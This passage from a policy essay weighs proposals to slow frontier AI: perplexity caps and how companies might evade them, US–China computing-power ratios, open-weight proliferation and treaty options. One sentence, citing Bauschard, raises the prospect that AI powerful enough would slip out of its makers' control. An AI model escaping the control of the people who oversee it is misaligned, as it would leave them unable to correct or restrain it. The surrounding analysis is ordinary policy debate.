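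Researchers measure a model's loss by averaging −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Pachocki's proposal uses perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of that average. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A limit would forbid companies from training a model whose perplexity is too low.

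Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on the rate of progress has the advantage of counting better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. The loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen about seven times as fast as before, so a limit based on the old rate would have taken effect early.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss. On a capability index, o3 scored 149, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

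According to Lorica, Anthropic also argues that the limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Anthropic adds that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then use them all at once when the limit rose.

An index of test scores would capture the effects of the later training, and Kaplan tracks one alongside loss. But tests become obsolete as models improve. Lorica would also watch how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Those measures are closer to the danger, but harder to turn into a number that companies could promise not to exceed.

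A company could also cheat by making its model's perplexity look worse than the model's abilities warrant. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, its measured perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also suspect that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher.

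They still support the proposal, because even an imperfect limit would slow AI somewhat and companies could improve the limit. Their most important warning for proliferation is that companies would discover better algorithms but not use them. Someone could leak or steal these algorithms, and a rival outside the agreement could use them immediately. A limit on models therefore works better with a limit on the research behind them.

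### Nine times the computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could probably slow down without China's agreement. American companies are only months ahead in research, but the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that Parrack thinks would take China years to overcome.

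The nine-to-one figure is for whole countries. Parrack puts a leading American company's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 times, and estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally good. This is close to a square-root rule:

research speed ≈ √(computing power), and √3.5 ≈ 1.9

By the same rule, the American company could match its rival's research speed with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If it had used up a six-month lead on safety work, it could return to full speed and rebuild the lead in about seven months.

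The other half of the argument is about using AI rather than improving it. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power, China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers, 17 times China's remaining half unit. If three American companies each used half a unit for research, the United States would still have 15 times as much left as China.

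Parrack adds that pacing might slow a company less than it seems to. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A slower company might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also have more time to protect its weights from theft, which could quickly erase much of its lead.

The number nine is uncertain. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American advantage at about seven times. Some of China's chips are smuggled, which makes them hard to count. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

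The advantage may also not last. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, forecasts how it would change under looser or stricter American controls on chips and rented computing power. The last two columns of the table apply Parrack's reasoning to those forecasts, assuming that a single company's advantage changes in proportion to the country's.

| Case | US computing power relative to China's | Research speed of a US company relative to a Chinese one | Computing power left for use, relative to China's |
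|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 9 times | 1.9 times | 17 times |
| Looser controls, 2030, China makes plenty of chips | 3 times | 1.1 times | 5 times |
| Looser controls, 2030, China makes few | 5 times | 1.4 times | 9 times |
| Strict controls, 2027 | 12 times | 2.2 times | 23 times |
| Strict controls, 2030, China makes plenty of chips | 5 times | 1.4 times | 9 times |
| Strict controls, 2030, China makes few | 17 times | 2.6 times | 33 times |

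The two studies may count computing power differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But in the second row, the advantage in research speed almost disappears, and rebuilding a six-month lead would take at least five years. The advantage in using AI remains in every row.

The same rule gives a rough idea of how long the United States could keep up the 15% cap alone. If both companies would otherwise spend 64% of their computing power on improving AI, the cap would cut the American company's research speed to about 0.9 times its rival's. A six-month lead would then last about five years. If the United States had only three times China's computing power, the lead would last about one year.

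Another reason to doubt the calculation is that the American lead has stayed around half a year. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast, it should have grown by almost a month every month. Perhaps computing power mattered less when people did nearly all the research, and will matter more as AI takes over that work, as Parrack expects. Chinese developers may also be making up the difference by copying. If so, a faster American company will struggle to rebuild its lead until it stops the copying, which will also slow Chinese developers down.

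Parrack considers some other ways the argument could fail, including China pooling computing power when American companies can't. If three equal Chinese companies combined their computing power, the American company's 3.5-fold advantage would fall to about 1.2-fold, and it would do research only 1.1 times as fast.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win at AI by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and developing countries are building on them.

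Leavy is right that the plan leaves little room for American open-weight models at the frontier, since nobody can recall a downloaded model after finding a fault. For someone worried about proliferation, that is a reason to support the plan. But if only the United States adopts it, people who want open weights will use Chinese models, so the United States would lose some influence and the world would gain little protection.

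Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a lead matters as much as Leavy and Amodei assume. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and engineers. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that its makers will still control it.

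This is a good reply to people who treat every lost month as a disaster. It is weaker for hacking, where a few months' lead can let defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. It is also weaker if AI soon does all AI research, because a small lead might then grow very quickly. Rhodium Group considers the fundamental question for American chip controls to be whether that happens.

Anthropic has a lot to gain from a slowdown, which tends to keep the leaders ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. The November essay partly answers this objection by calling for laws that would bind Anthropic too. The support of two rivals also counts in Amodei's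 favour, since they would be giving up a chance to overtake Anthropic.

China's state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back the country's AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

Beijing had some grounds for objecting to Amodei's plan to slow AI. Amodei asked for cooperation with China, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. Chinese leaders would understand this as a proposal for everyone to slow down while the United States stays ahead.

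The safety argument could still be sincere. The chip controls would let American companies slow down without losing their lead, so Amodei needs them if China refuses to cooperate. But they may also make China more likely to refuse.

### If safety takes many years

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and seems to think the United States could achieve most of this on its own. The AI Futures Project thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, because it doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement is probably necessary.

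The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get an international deal, which could be Plan A, the group's own plan for a delay until 2040, or Plan S, the treaty by Scher and colleagues that would also restrict research. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would fall back on Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China while also trying to slow China down.

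Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first or people to miss out on its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

If making AI safe takes one or two years, the American advantage in computing power could plausibly allow a slowdown of that length. If it takes ten years, even Parrack's nine-to-one ratio would offer little protection, because China would have a decade to build chip factories.

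Getting China to agree would be hard. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect it to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to seek a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it might also persuade China's leaders that they need their own chips more urgently than they need an agreement.

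China has shown some signs of interest. Castillo and Chan note that the head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent AI security risks. The two governments have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less trust than a limit on research, because neither country has to give anything up.

### One company, one country or everyone

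Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the leading company, and a second company, with closed models, is two months behind. If the leader stops for six months, the second company overtakes it after two. If open-weight developers keep their old pace, they are then only four months behind the frontier. The public can download models with a given capability on the same date as before, but defenders have two months less to prepare. Anthropic's six-week delay would have an even smaller effect, since Anthropic's research would continue.

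If all American companies slow down, whether and how soon Chinese open-weight developers catch up depends on how much they rely on American progress. Suppose the American companies halve their speed when they are six months ahead. Developers who do all their own research catch up in a year, while those who only copy never do. If half of a developer's progress depends on American progress, catching up takes two years, and probably longer, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows.

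*America First*, a blog post, suggests that if foreign models get much of their ability from American ones, slowing American companies alone might be nearly as effective as a global slowdown, and much faster to arrange. Its author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American companies now use, so the share is below 100%.

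The same post raises a less demanding option, in which companies slow their public releases more than their research. Followers would have less to distil, so open-weight models would fall further behind the leading companies' best models, and selected defenders could use the unreleased models in the meantime. This would be a good way to limit misuse, but it would do little about Amodei's first concern, because AI would still be building better AI inside the companies, and fewer outsiders could see how fast this was happening.

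If every country slows down, the effect depends on the form of the agreement. Suppose all developers run at half speed. Open-weight developers then need a year to make what used to be six months of progress, so their lag behind the leading companies doubles and defenders have twice as long to prepare.

A fixed limit on capabilities would let others catch up. If every developer agrees not to go beyond a certain level, the leaders stop there and open-weight developers reach it six months later. Anyone can then download a model as capable as the best in the world. That may be acceptable if the limit is low enough. But if models at the limit can already help someone attack a power grid or make a virus, the agreement would also have to stop developers from publishing their weights.
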